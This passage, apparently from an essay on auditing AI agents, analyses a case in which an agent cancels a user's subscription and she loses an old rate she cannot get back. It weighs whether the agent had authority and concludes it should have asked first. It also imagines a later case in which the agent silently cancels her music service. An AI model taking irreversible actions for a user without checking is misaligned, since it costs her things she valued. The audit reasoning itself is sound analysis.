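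It would help to show this record to a few reviewers who don't know what happened next and ask each what the agent should have done. Mixing it with records from users who were pleased would stop the reviewers from assuming every case ended badly.

The auditor can then answer the three questions about authority, intention and outcome separately, since they draw on different evidence.

| Question | Finding | What could change it |
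|---|---|---|
| Had she authorized the cancellation? | Probably yes | Signs before the cancellation that she was using the course or wanted to keep it |
| What did she intend in January? | To stop paying for things she had forgotten. Whether she would have exempted the course is unclear | Anything she wrote at the time about the course or about old rates |
| Which outcome is better for her, by her own choices? | Cancelling and keeping are unranked. A pause may be better than either | Evidence of whether she could have paused in January, and whether she would have accepted a pause in April |

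I think the agent had the authority to act, because the user's January instruction covered the course and she hadn't withdrawn any of it beforehand. The best counterargument is that a reasonable agent wouldn't have believed she wanted to lose a rate she couldn't get back. That argument would be strong if she stood to lose thousands of dollars. She stood to lose 6 dollars a month, so I don't think it outweighs a plain instruction, though reviewers could reasonably disagree.

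The auditor can use the complaint to answer the other two questions, because they aren't about what the agent could have known. The complaint is some evidence of what she meant in January, though hindsight weakens it, and better evidence that she would have kept the course in April. If the cancellation was authorized, neither answer changes that.

Even if the auditor finds that the agent had authority to cancel, the agent may still have acted carelessly. On the figures used earlier, asking her was better than cancelling unless the chance that she wanted the course was below about 3%, and little in the April record justified that much confidence. The agent should have stopped to ask if the cancellation page showed the price of rejoining, but it's hard to see what it did wrong if the provider disclosed that price only afterwards. The auditor should also find out why the agent didn't ask. If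 its maker had set it to avoid questions, the fault lies mainly with that setting, and the same thing will happen to other users until somebody changes it. The auditor shouldn't blame the user for leaving out an approval step, because a product that depends on carefully drafted instructions should help users write them.

So if the price was visible, the auditor should conclude that the agent had authority to cancel but should have asked first. If the auditor reports only "authorized" or only "the user objected", the report will mislead whoever has to act on it.

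The user's loss can be repaired before the auditor reaches that verdict. If the provider refuses to restore the old rate, the maker could offer to cover the difference, whoever was at fault. The auditor shouldn't treat the offer as an admission of fault, or the user's acceptance of it as approval of the agent's action.

The complaint also changes what the agent may do from then on. If she gets the course back, the agent knows she doesn't want it cancelled, so the January instruction no longer covers it. It is less certain whether the instruction still covers her other subscriptions, so the agent should ask her how far any exception extends. Suppose it doesn't ask, and in May it silently cancels her unused music service, which also had an old rate. An auditor would again rebuild the record as it stood when the agent acted, which would now include the April complaint.
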